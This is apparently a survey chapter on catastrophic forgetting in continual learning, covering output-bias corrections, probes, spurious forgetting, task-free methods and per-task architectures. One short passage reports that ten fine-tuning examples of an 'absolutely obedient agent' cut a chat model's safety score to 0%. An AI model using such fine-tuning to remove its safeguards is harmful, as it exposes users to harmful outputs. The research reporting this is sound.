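| Cat | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Duck | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 |

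The network classifies the cat as a dog and the chicken as a duck. Subtracting 2 from every dog and duck score corrects both errors and keeps the other two answers right. Any constant between 1 and 4.5 would work. But the photographs of the dog and the duck don't show that a correction is needed, since the network already classifies them correctly. Only a photograph from the earlier task shows that the constant has to be above 1.

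In the next case, the feature extractor gives a cat and a dog almost the same features, so their scores are almost the same too.

| Photograph | Cat | Chicken | Dog | Duck | Lead of new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Dog | 3.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The constant must be above 2.1 to correct the cat's classification and below 1.9 to keep the dog's correct, so no constant works. If the two photographs had identical features, no output layer could separate them, so this is a failure of discrimination.

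The four-point example from the previous section shows that different output weights can sometimes correct errors that adding a constant to the new classes' scores cannot. With Lesort and colleagues' class vectors, the scores of classes 2 and 3 would have to fall by more than 3 to correct $x_0$ and rise by more than 6 to correct $x_3$. No constant can do both, but an output layer with different weights can classify all four points correctly. With the alternative vectors $A_2 = (0, -1)$ and $A_3 = (-2, 0)$, which misclassified only $x_0$, subtracting 1.5 from the scores of classes 2 and 3 corrects the error without causing new ones.

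### Corrections fitted on old examples

The most direct correction is balanced fine-tuning. After every task, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues retrained only the output layer on their stored images. With equal numbers of images from every class, the updates that raise and lower each score roughly cancel. The method can change every output weight, so it can correct more than a constant shift, but it needs stored images of every old class.

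A small store of old images may not be enough to recalibrate the outputs. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, trained image classifiers with replay and compared each network's own outputs with those of a linear classifier trained afterwards on the same frozen features. Storing a few old images kept the old classes separable in the features, but the network's own outputs remained much worse than the linear classifier's, and the gap closed only when the store held nearly all the old data. Their explanation is that, after long training, the stored images of a class bunch tightly around their average, so many different boundaries separate them perfectly. Unseen images of the same class are more spread out, so many of those boundaries misclassify some of them.

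With so little old data, it makes sense to estimate fewer numbers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, introduced bias correction (BiC), which estimates two. It leaves the old scores alone and replaces each new score $o_k$ with

$$q_k = \alpha o_k + \beta.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -2$, this is the subtraction that corrected the first table. BiC first trains the network on new and stored images, using distillation to preserve its old outputs. It then freezes the network and fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on images held out from training, with equal numbers per class. Holding them out matters because a network fits its training images unusually well, so its scores on those images are a poor guide to its scores on other images of the old classes.

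Wu and colleagues tested BiC on CIFAR-100, divided into five tasks of 20 classes. They stored 2,000 old images and held out a tenth of them for the correction.

| Accuracy on all classes so far (%) | 20 classes | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.05 | 72.22 | 59.41 | 50.43 | 40.34 |
| BiC | 84.00 | 74.69 | 67.93 | 61.25 | 56.69 |
| Output layer retrained on all data | 84.39 | 76.15 | 69.51 | 64.03 | 60.93 |

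Before BiC's correction, the network strongly tended to assign old images to the latest 20 classes. BiC recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy that retraining the whole output layer on all the data would have added. Holding out more of the stored images lowered final accuracy, which fell to 51.17% when 40% were set aside, because fewer old images were left for training the features.

The benefit was larger on harder problems. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes in ten tasks and 20,000 stored images, BiC finished at 73.2%. An earlier method that fine-tunes on a balanced set reached 52.0%, which Wu and colleagues estimated from a graph in that method's paper.

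BiC shifts all the new classes together, so it doesn't reduce confusion between two new classes or between two old ones. It also can't be added directly to a penalty method that stores no images, because there would be nothing to fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on. *Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory* (2021) proposes learning the correction on other datasets, where examples of every class are available, and reusing the fitted values. This works only to the extent that the bias develops similarly on different datasets.

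### Corrections that use no old examples

Weight-norm alignment relies on the observation that newer classes tend to have longer weight vectors. After each task, it multiplies the new vectors by the average length of the old ones divided by the average length of the new ones. If the new vectors are twice as long, this halves the new scores, which also corrects the first table. The method needs only the old output weights, which the network already has. However, nothing in the method tests whether length is a good measure of the bias. In the second table, halving the new scores would correct the cat but misclassify the dog.

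Cosine scores remove length altogether:

$$z_k = s\,\frac{\langle \phi(x), A_k \rangle}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert\,\lVert A_k \rVert},$$

where $s$ is a scale shared by all classes. Only the angle between the features and the class vector counts. This also requires no old data, although the network has to use these scores from the start of training. The softmax gradient can still turn the new vectors towards features that old classes share. In Lesort and colleagues' version of the four-point example, $x_0$ has a cosine of 0.71 with its own class vector and 0.89 with the vector of class 3, so the error remains.

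Another option is to restrict the softmax to the classes of the current task, which prevents the downward push on old classes. On a photograph of a dog, the loss then compares only dog and duck, and the slopes for cat and chicken are zero. This requires a record of which classes belong to the current task, but nothing from old tasks. However, the network no longer learns to score dog above cat on photographs of dogs, so old and new scores can end up on unrelated scales, as they did in Lesort and colleagues' example.

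Khademi Nori and Kim tested four methods that correct bias without stored images. The labels trick restricts the softmax to the current classes. CWR trains the output weights for each task separately and keeps a copy of them. CWR+ also shifts each task's output weights so that they average zero, and AR1 combines CWR+ with the SI penalty.

| Final accuracy (%) | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
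|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 19.93 | 18.77 | 8.41 | 18.70 |
| CWR | 30.96 | 18.63 | 21.98 | 40.11 |
| CWR+ | 39.02 | 22.69 | 9.29 | 40.78 |
| Labels trick | 33.01 | 19.21 | 23.35 | 41.55 |
| AR1 | 49.38 | 25.13 | 21.01 | 44.13 |
| Joint training | 98.23 | 82.07 | 54.08 | 71.85 |

AR1 beats EWC by 29 points on Split MNIST and by 6 on Split CIFAR-10, but it remains 49 and 57 points below joint training. CWR does no better than EWC on Split CIFAR-10, and CWR+ adds less than a point on Split CIFAR-100. The methods also differ in how much they let the feature extractor change, so the table does not isolate the effect of correcting the outputs.

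Khademi Nori and Kim attribute the remaining gap partly to how few parameters a bias correction changes. Wu and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since two parameters were enough for a 16-point gain when old images were available to fit them. The gap more likely remains because these methods have no old examples to fit a correction on and because their features do not separate the classes well enough.

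### Reading old features with a new output layer

Researchers use a linear probe to measure how much accuracy a better output layer could recover. They freeze the network after later tasks, train a new output layer on the old task's training data, and test it on that task's test images. If accuracy fell only because the old output layer no longer fits the features, the probe should do much better.

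Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, describe an extreme case. If later training only shuffled the order of the features, the old output layer would fail completely, although the network had lost no information. They used probes on a ResNet-18 trained on Split CIFAR-100, with ten tasks and the task label supplied.

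| Accuracy on the first task (%) | Just after learning it | Own outputs after ten tasks | Probe after ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 82.1 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 82.7 | 52.1 | 74.2 |

Without protection, output accuracy fell by 61 points, and the probe recovered 44 of them. Making the network four times as wide raised the probe's accuracy from 64.8% to 70.5% but hardly improved output accuracy, so measuring only the outputs would have missed the gain.

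In a further experiment, Davari and colleagues ran only five images per class from each old task through the final network, averaged their features for each class, and assigned test images to the class with the nearest average. Accuracy on the first task was 48.0%, close to the 52.1% from replaying five images per class throughout training. They had trained this network with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of same-class images together, so some of the difference from ordinary fine-tuning comes from the loss.

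These probes choose among ten classes from a single task, so they show that the network can recover distinctions within a task, but not that it can distinguish classes from different tasks, such as cats and dogs. They also use data from past tasks, so they measure what recalibration could achieve, but a system that has stored no such data cannot use them.

A successful probe also doesn't prove that the network remembered anything. In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) point out that features are often useful for a task before the network trains on it. They therefore divide the accuracy lost after a task by the accuracy gained while learning it. For example, if a probe scores 60% before a task, 75% just after it and 62% later, it has lost 13 of the 15 points it gained, or 87%. If the accuracy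 of the network's own outputs goes from 20% (chance for five classes) to 75% and then to 22%, they have lost 96% of their gain. By this measure, forgetting is almost as severe in the features as in the outputs.

Hess and colleagues found this pattern on 19 tasks of five classes each from MiniImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Relative to what each task had added, forgetting was about as large in the features as in the outputs, except for the first few tasks. To examine those, they trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. Right after training on that task, the first network's probe accuracy on it was 12 to 23 percentage points higher than the second network's. By the end of the sequence, the difference was about 2 points or less, so the first network had kept mostly information that it could also have learned from the other tasks.

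Recalibration can use useful features regardless of where they came from, as long as old examples are available to fit a new output layer. But the result undermines the idea that the network retains old knowledge and only needs a better output layer to use it. Penalties made little difference. With MAS, the features lost a smaller share of what they had gained, but the network also learned less. Average accuracy on a task just after learning it was 79.2% with MAS and 86.0% with sequential fine-tuning.

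### Spurious forgetting in language models

Facts test retention better than images, because a network cannot predict an invented person's birthday from general features. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, a birth city, an employer and three other attributes. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people, and next to answer questions about 20,000 new people.

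Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps on the new people. To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it briefly on the questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they did this after those 150 steps, and to 96% when they did it at the end of the new task. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so the model must still have stored those facts. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task.

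Something similar happened in an existing chat model, LLaMa-2-7B-Chat. Ten training examples that taught it to act as an absolutely obedient agent cut its safety score on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%.

EWC did little to prevent the loss on the invented people.

| Final accuracy (%) | Questions about old people | Questions about new people |
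|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 10^6$ | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 10^7$ | 9.3 | 94.4 |
| Bottom layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 20% of old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |

Increasing the penalty tenfold hurt both tasks. Zheng and colleagues traced much of the lost alignment to the bottom layers, and found that EWC did not assign these layers especially high importance. Freezing them helped more than the EWC penalty did, but accuracy was still far below what the model could have reached with the facts it had stored.

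*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that task alignment mostly concerns the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of an answer. This would explain why a few training steps can destroy this alignment and why retraining only the output layers can restore it.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a cause of forgetting that closely resembles task-recency bias. They trained a small language model on facts about two groups of invented people, using separate lists of answers for each group. For example, the two groups' home towns came from different lists of cities. They then trained the model on new people whose answers came only from the second group's lists. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly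 declined.

To separate the causes, they measured how much the score of each possible answer had changed, averaged over all the first group's facts about the same attribute. Subtracting this average eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. The correction is like subtracting a constant, but with a separate constant for each answer. The slow decline came from changes specific to each fact, which no common correction can undo. The same model can therefore have both spurious and real forgetting.

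Computing that average requires the old facts. Palit and colleagues tried an edit to the language model OLMo 2 1B that needs only a copy of the old weights. They removed the single largest direction of the change that training made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but once the model had learned some of them, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model did at the same accuracy on new ones. This is the strongest evidence here that some recalibration is possible without old data, although it comes from one model and concerns recall of facts, not classification without task labels.

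### When stored class averages go stale

Some methods store the average features of each class instead of using output weights. They assign an image to the class with the nearest average, as Davari and colleagues did with their five images per class. Training on new classes does not change the stored averages, so task-recency bias cannot build up in the usual way. But the averages go out of date as later training changes the features.

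Suppose the stored average for cats is (0, 0). Training on the second task moves a typical cat's features to (3, 1) and puts the average for dogs at (4, 1). The cat is now 3.2 units from the stored cat average and 1 unit from the dog average, so the method classifies it as a dog. The two classes are still separable, and replacing the outdated cat average with the current one, (3, 1), would correct the error.

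When Lanzillotta and colleagues trained without replay, the averages of old classes changed sharply soon after each new task began. They lost almost all of their component in the directions that distinguish the current classes, and by this measure looked no different from classes the network had never trained on.

EWC does not hold the features still enough to prevent this. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) kept probes from a first task and applied them to the features after training on a second. Accuracy fell most with sequential fine-tuning and EWC. A linear correction that mapped the new features back towards the old ones recovered most of the lost accuracy. Only Learning without Forgetting recovered fully, so a simple movement of the features does not explain all of the damage under the other methods.

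Recomputing the averages from a few stored images helps, but the estimates are biased. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that averages from small stores lie too far from the centre of all the features, because training pushes the few stored examples outwards. The stored images also miss much of the variation within each class. A classifier that used these estimates of each class's average and spread did worse than the network's own outputs.

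A method with no stored images could instead run the new images through the old and new versions of the feature extractor and measure how far their features moved. If the new images are of dogs, this would show how the features of dogs had drifted, but the features of cats from an earlier task may have moved differently.

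## Streams without marked task boundaries

In nearly all the experiments so far, the method was given the task boundaries during training. At each boundary, EWC saves the current weights as its reference values and measures their importance, while Learning without Forgetting copies the old network. Synaptic Intelligence adds to each weight's credit at every training step, but it updates the penalty only when a task ends, as Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018) point out in *Task-Free Continual Learning*.

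Such a signal carries less information than a task label, because it marks a change without identifying the new task. *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina et al., 2018) argues that it is also much easier to obtain, since simple statistics of the data or of the rewards in a game often shift when the task does. If every task has its own classes, the training labels are enough to detect the change. For example, if dogs first appear in the second task, the first photograph labelled "dog" marks its start. Changes are harder to detect when the classes stay the same while the images change, or when old classes keep coming back.

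### Badly timed measurements

The important weight from the two-weight example shows the effect of bad timing. Task A moves it from 3 to 1 and gives it an importance of 10, and task B pulls it back towards 3. The table uses $\lambda = 1$.

| When EWC measures importance | Reference value | Stiffness | Weight after task B | Loss on task A | Loss on task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of task A | 1 | 10 | 1.18 | 0.17 | 1.65 |
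| Halfway through task A | 2 | 10 | 2.09 | 5.95 | 0.41 |
| 100 times at the end of task A | 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Only after task B | – | – | 3.00 | 20.00 | 0.00 |

If EWC takes its measurements too early, its penalty pulls the weight toward a half-learned value and interferes with the rest of task A, so the weight settles at 1.5 instead of 1. If EWC takes them too late, the model has already forgotten what the penalty was meant to protect. Even a short delay can be too long, since Zheng and colleagues' language model lost most of its accuracy on old questions within 150 steps.

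Measuring importance too often counts the same evidence repeatedly. After 100 measurements, even the unimportant weight, with an importance of 0.1, has a stiffness of 10 and stops at 1.18 instead of 2.82. Very stiff springs can also make training unstable. With a step size of 0.01 and a stiffness of 1,000, each correction is ten times the distance to the reference value, so the weight lands nine times as far away on the other side. Aljundi and colleagues warn that adding up frequent importance estimates makes the gradients explode in this way.

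When one task gradually gives way to the next, there is no ideal time to compute the importances. Importances computed midway through the change describe a mixture of both tasks. Waiting until the end leaves the old task unprotected while its share of the data shrinks. But the overlap also helps, because the network trains on examples of both tasks together for a while, much as it would with replay.

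### A running estimate

Schwarz and colleagues introduced online EWC, which adds a decay factor to Huszár's single penalty. After task $i$, it updates the accumulated importance $F_i^*$ of each weight from the newly measured importance $F_i$:

$$F_i^* = \gamma F_{i-1}^* + F_i.$$

During the next task, the penalty uses $\gamma F_i^*$ as the stiffness and the weights at the end of task $i$ as the reference values. The decay factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and was originally meant to handle tasks that return. Ideally, the method would subtract a returning task's old importances from the total before adding the new ones, but that requires knowing which task has returned. Online EWC instead shrinks all the old importances slightly.

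With $\gamma = 0.95$, the first task's importances have shrunk to 8% of their original size by the time the network trains on the fiftieth task. If every task adds the same amount, the total levels off at 20 times that amount, which limits the rigidity that would build up if importances were added without decay.

Online EWC also needs much less storage than EWC with separate penalties. Schwarz and colleagues compared the two on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, treating each alphabet as a task. Online EWC stored about 446,000 numbers, while EWC with separate penalties stored 11.1 million. After one pass through the alphabets, online EWC scored 70.0% and EWC with separate penalties scored 67.3%.

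Its single reference point makes online EWC more vulnerable to early measurements than the original EWC. Schwarz and colleagues tested both on five versions of permuted MNIST with a very small network, varying the number of training steps per task. With only 500 or 1,000 steps, the original EWC retained the tasks better because it kept the earlier reference points. They had not tuned the settings, so the test shows that this weakness can occur but gives little evidence of how often.

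Despite its name, online EWC still requires a signal at each boundary. It only removes the need to know which task has begun.

### Watching the loss

Aljundi and colleagues set out to replace that signal with something the network produces anyway, its training loss. They adapted Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) as follows:

1. Track the mean and variance of the last few losses.
2. When both fall below set thresholds, treat this as a plateau, save the weights as reference values and measure importance.
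3. Take no further measurements until the mean loss rises more than one standard deviation above its level on that plateau. If the plateau had a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean would have to pass 0.25.
4. After such a peak, start looking for the next plateau.

A stream provides no complete dataset on which to measure parameter importance, and the last few examples may be unrepresentative. The method therefore keeps a buffer of up to 100 examples with the highest losses, which it uses both to measure importance and for further training. It averages the importance estimates instead of adding them, so the penalty doesn't grow without limit. The drawback is that after ten measurements, each one contributes only a tenth of the average.

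In one test, a network learned to recognise the actors in six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory* from their faces, shown in order of appearance. An annotator indicated whether two consecutive sequences showed the same person. Without the penalty, accuracy rose at first but began to fall after the third episode. With the penalty, accuracy kept rising and ended as high as that of a network that saw the same faces once in shuffled order. Training on the shuffled faces many times gave an accuracy only 8% higher.

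This is good evidence that a penalty can work without marked boundaries, but it provides little evidence about cross-task discrimination because the network had no separate output for each actor. It learned to place faces of different people far apart, and at test time it compared each face with five stored pictures of every actor, taken from different episodes. Part of the benefit came from the buffer, which improved results with and without the penalty.

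The procedure relies on the loss settling after each change and jumping at the next one. If the data drifts slowly enough for the network to keep up, the loss may never jump, and the method would keep the importances from the first plateau and protect nothing learned since. Aljundi and colleagues also found that the penalty sometimes slowed adaptation, especially when the new data was more informative than the old.

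### Updating at every step

In the Bayesian derivation of EWC, nothing requires the data to arrive in tasks. The posterior after one batch can serve as the prior for the next. Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, built a method on this idea, called Bayesian Gradient Descent. It stores a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each weight and updates both after every batch. The mean follows the gradient of the batch loss $L$, averaged over weights drawn from the current distribution:

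$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i - \eta\,\sigma_i^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right],$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. When the standard deviations are small, their rule for $\sigma_i$ comes down to roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} \leftarrow \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} + h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the curvature of the batch loss in that weight. The quantity $1/\sigma_i^2$ therefore plays the part of EWC's importance, and it grows a little with every batch that depends on the weight. A weight with an importance of 10 takes steps a hundredth the size of those of a weight with an importance of 0.1.

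Changing the step size also avoids a problem with penalties that pull weights toward reference values, as EWC's does. If EWC reset those values to the current weights before every step, the penalty's gradient would be zero at each step and the penalty would have no effect.

Zeno and colleagues tested the method on permuted MNIST without signaling the task switches. It performed about as well as Synaptic Intelligence and variational continual learning, which were both given the task boundaries. A later version, in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates* (Zeno, Golan and colleagues, 2020), averaged about 88% accuracy after ten tasks with abrupt switches and about 94% with gradual ones. The gradual test used a network with twice as many units per layer, so the gap does not measure how much gradual switching helped. A variant that tracks some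 interactions between weights, and needs more computation, lost only about 2% with abrupt switches and under 1% with gradual ones. In both tests, the method beat versions of online EWC and MAS that consolidated at every step.

The theory treats each batch as new evidence, but these experiments went through each task's images many times, up to 300 in one case, so the method counted the same images repeatedly. A real stream would allow far less training on each image. Like EWC, the less computationally demanding version ignores interactions between weights.

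Zeno and colleagues also tested Bayesian Gradient Descent on class-incremental Split MNIST, where it did no better than the other methods. They then applied the labels trick, which restricts the softmax to the classes present in the current batch. Adam and SGD in the table are standard optimizers with no protection against forgetting.

| Final accuracy on Split MNIST (%) | All classes compared | With the labels trick |
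|---|---|---|
| Adam | 19.7 | 37.5 |
| SGD | 19.5 | 52.7 |
| EWC | 19.8 | 38.0 |
| Online EWC | 19.8 | 37.7 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 19.7 | 58.4 |
| MAS | 19.5 | 60.4 |
| Bayesian Gradient Descent | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| Joint training | 97.5 | – |

Removing the need for task boundaries did not improve cross-task discrimination, and correcting the outputs mattered more than the choice of penalty. The training rule alone changed the score without a penalty by 15 points, so the table does not show how much Synaptic Intelligence and MAS contributed.

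Other methods work without task boundaries by keeping a history for each weight. *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (Leon, 2026) describes one by Elsayed and Mahmood (2024). The method estimates how much the loss would rise if a weight were removed, then shrinks the updates to useful weights and adds noise to the others so that they can still learn. Its results were comparable to or better than those of EWC and Synaptic Intelligence.

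### When old classes come back

If photographs of cats reappear after the network has learned dogs, training can use them to compare the two classes on cat images for the first time. How much this helps depends on how the photographs reappear.

If the whole first task comes back as a block, with cats and chickens but no dogs, training can lower the dog score on every image, which reverses the task-recency bias. This may partly explain why penalty methods still did badly when Farquhar and Gal repeated the five tasks of Split MNIST several times. If cats and dogs appear in the same batch, lowering one score on every image no longer works, and the network has to find features that separate them.

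Schwarz and colleagues measured the effect of repeated blocks on Omniglot by training on the 50 alphabets five times in the same order. Their full method, Progress & Compress, trains one network on each new task without constraints, then trains a second network to imitate it, using online EWC to reduce the second network's forgetting of earlier tasks.

| Average accuracy on 50 alphabets (%) | After one pass | After five passes |
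|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 26.2 | 60.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 62.1 | 66.5 |
| EWC | 67.3 | 76.0 |
| Online EWC | 70.0 | 79.2 |
| Progress & Compress | 70.3 | 82.8 |

Repetition helped the network trained without a penalty most, and online EWC's lead over it shrank from 44 points to 18. A benchmark that never repeats a task can therefore overstate the value of a penalty. Some of the improvement came from more training. The test also seems not to have required comparisons between alphabets. If it had, a network that knew only the last of the 50 would have scored about 2%, far below the 26% for fine-tuning.

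The Si-Blurry scenario mixes old and new classes more finely. In *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, half of the classes recur, with a tenth of their images scattered across the stream. On CIFAR-100, each recurring class has about 50 scattered images, and a typical batch of 32 contains one or two scattered images in total. About three-quarters of all class pairs include at least one recurring class, so the stream itself provides a small amount of replay for most comparisons between classes.

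The networks started from a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet and were trained on each image once. The table includes SinglePrompt, the method proposed there, which keeps the transformer fixed and trains only a small set of extra inputs and an output layer that uses cosine similarity scores. The other figures come from *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025).

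| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 10.4 | 2.3 |
| Only the output layer trained | 23.1 | 16.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 36.5 | 20.6 |
| EWC | 52.8 | 20.7 |
| Replay, 500 stored images | 60.7 | 28.9 |
| SinglePrompt | 87.5 | 58.9 |

EWC's 42-point gain over fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 is far larger than its gains on the usual class-incremental tests. Both recurring classes and the pre-trained features may have contributed, but there is no EWC result from the same setup without recurrence to separate their effects. On ImageNet-R, EWC was less than 4 points better than training only the output layer.

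SinglePrompt's results suggest that recurrence matters little once a network has good features and corrected outputs. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 88.2% when every class could recur and 86.9% when none did. It uses the same restriction as the labels trick, so when no classes recur, training hardly ever compares classes from different tasks. The pre-trained features probably separated most of these classes already. Without the restriction, accuracy in the standard mixture fell from 87.5% to 51.8%, slightly below EWC's score. Much of EWC's deficit may therefore come from uncorrected outputs, although this comparison does not include EWC with the same correction.

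### Where to cut the stream

Even a method that ignores boundaries needs them for evaluation, because the usual forgetting measures compare accuracy on one task at different times.

Korte and colleagues used two small networks to study how the placement of task boundaries affects forgetting. The weights of one network, the teacher, moved smoothly along a fixed path, so the function it computed kept changing. The other network, the student, learned to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The researchers divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks, using 10,000 training examples in total and the same number of training steps each time. At the end, they measured the student's error on every task.

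When the path was divided more finely, the student ended with larger errors on the parts that differed most from the final task and smaller errors on the parts that resembled it, including some from much earlier. Reversing the task order reversed this pattern, and shuffling the tasks removed it.

The experiment changed the data as well as the labels on it. Each task used the teacher at a single point on the path, so a student with five tasks was trained on only five versions of the teacher, with ten passes through each task's examples before the next task. Korte and colleagues expect that if a training rule doesn't use the boundaries, moving them should change the forgetting measures but not the underlying errors. They trained the student with plain Adam and tested no penalty method. With EWC, moving a boundary would also change when the method measures importance and on which data.

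Filat and colleagues did include EWC. Their networks forecast the average connection duration for 100 internet addresses, using 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech provider. They kept the model and training budget the same and changed only the length of the tasks.

| Average forecasting error (× 1,000) | 9-day tasks | 30-day tasks | 44-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 |
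| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 |

EWC was the worst of the four methods with 9-day tasks and the best with 44-day tasks, although its lead over Learning without Forgetting was very small. The forgetting measure for fine-tuning was close to zero with the two shorter task lengths and 5.71 with the longest, so only the longest tasks caused much forgetting for a penalty to prevent.

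The columns are harder to compare than the rows. Filat and colleagues divided the values to be forecast by the largest value in each task's training data, so changing the task length also changed the scale of the errors. Some of the jump at 44 days could come from this change in scale.

They also propose a check that requires no training, which shifts each boundary by up to a day and measures how much the differences between tasks change. The average change was 0.12 for 9-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks, so the longer tasks were less sensitive to small shifts. Yet the 44-day division was the one that produced the unusual errors and put EWC first. A low score means that small boundary shifts barely change the tasks, but a different task length could still change which method wins.

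## Networks with separate parts for each task, and the problem of choosing between them

Dynamic architectures give each task its own weights, which prevents changes to old weights that a penalty would only discourage. This prevents ordinary forgetting, but the network must then select which weights to use for each input. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) lists this as one of two challenges for designs that add an expert network for every task. The other is that the number of weights grows with the number of tasks.

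### A new column for each task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, start with one ordinary network, which they call a column. When the second task begins, they freeze the first column and add another with random weights. Each layer of the new column receives input from the layer below it and, through side connections, from the same level of every older column:

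$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\,h_{j,i-1} + W_{k,i}\,h_{k,i-1}\Big).$$

Here $h_{k,i}$ is the output of layer $i$ in column $k$, $W$ contains the column's own weights, $U$ contains the side connections from column $j$, and $f$ replaces negative values with zero. Information flows only from old columns to new ones, so later learning cannot affect an old column's output.

The side connections let new tasks reuse old features. On a set of 3D maze games, a two-column network's average score during training was 4.9 times that of a network trained from scratch. For a network fine-tuned from an earlier game, the ratio was 2.4. The median ratios were almost equal (1.15 and 1.12), so a few games account for most of the difference.

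The number of side connections also grows quickly, because every new column connects to all the earlier ones. Ten tasks need 45 sets of connections, and 100 tasks need 4,950. Rusu and colleagues limit this growth by compressing the old features before passing them on. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) uses a low-rank link, which replaces the full table of $d^2$ weights between two layers of width $d$ with two thin tables that together hold $2rd$ weights. With $d = 512$ and $r = 8$, this is 8,192 weights instead of 262,144. According to the same paper, features from unrelated tasks can act as noise and make a new column perform worse than if it had learned alone.

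### Dividing one network among tasks

*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) keeps the network at a fixed size. After training on a task, it removes the half or three-quarters of that task's weights in each layer that are closest to zero. It briefly retrains the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy, then freezes them. It trains the removed weights on the next task, which can also use the frozen weights without changing them.

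In the PackNet experiments, a network trained on ImageNet learned three more tasks: recognising bird species, car models and kinds of flowers. Its error on cars was 15.8%, compared with 14.0% for a separate network and 56.4% for a new output layer on unchanged features. The combined network took up 595 MB, compared with 2,173 MB for four separate networks. Making room for the new tasks raised the error on ImageNet from 28.4% to 30.9%.

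The free weights eventually run out. If 75% of the weights trained on each task are released for later tasks, the first task keeps 25% of the network, the second keeps 19%, and less than 6% is free after ten tasks.

Hard attention to the task (HAT), from Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, reserves whole units instead of individual weights, and learns which ones to reserve during training. For each task $t$ and layer $l$, it trains a list of numbers $e_l^t$ and turns them into a mask

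$$a_l^t = \sigma(s\,e_l^t),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. A large $s$ makes almost every entry close to 0, which switches a unit off, or 1, which leaves it on. While a later task trains, HAT multiplies the gradient of the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ by

$$1 - \min(a_i^{\le t}, a_j^{\le t}),$$

where $a^{\le t}$ is the largest mask value that any task so far has given the unit. If earlier tasks use both units, the weight cannot change. If they use only one of them, the weight can change safely, because their masks switch off the other. An extra term in the loss discourages each task from claiming more new units than it needs.

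Serrà and colleagues trained networks of equal size on eight image datasets in random order, with the task label available. On their scale, 0 matches joint training and −1 matches guessing. HAT scored −0.06, progressive networks −0.11, EWC −0.25 and sequential fine-tuning −0.66. Progressive networks cannot forget, so their shortfall comes from weaker learning. Each task's column had to be small because the total size was fixed.

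HAT also runs short of capacity. *AdaHAT* (2026) reports that methods of this kind degrade drastically once a long sequence of tasks has used up the network. To address this, it allows small changes to the reserved weights, so it no longer guarantees that old tasks are unaffected.

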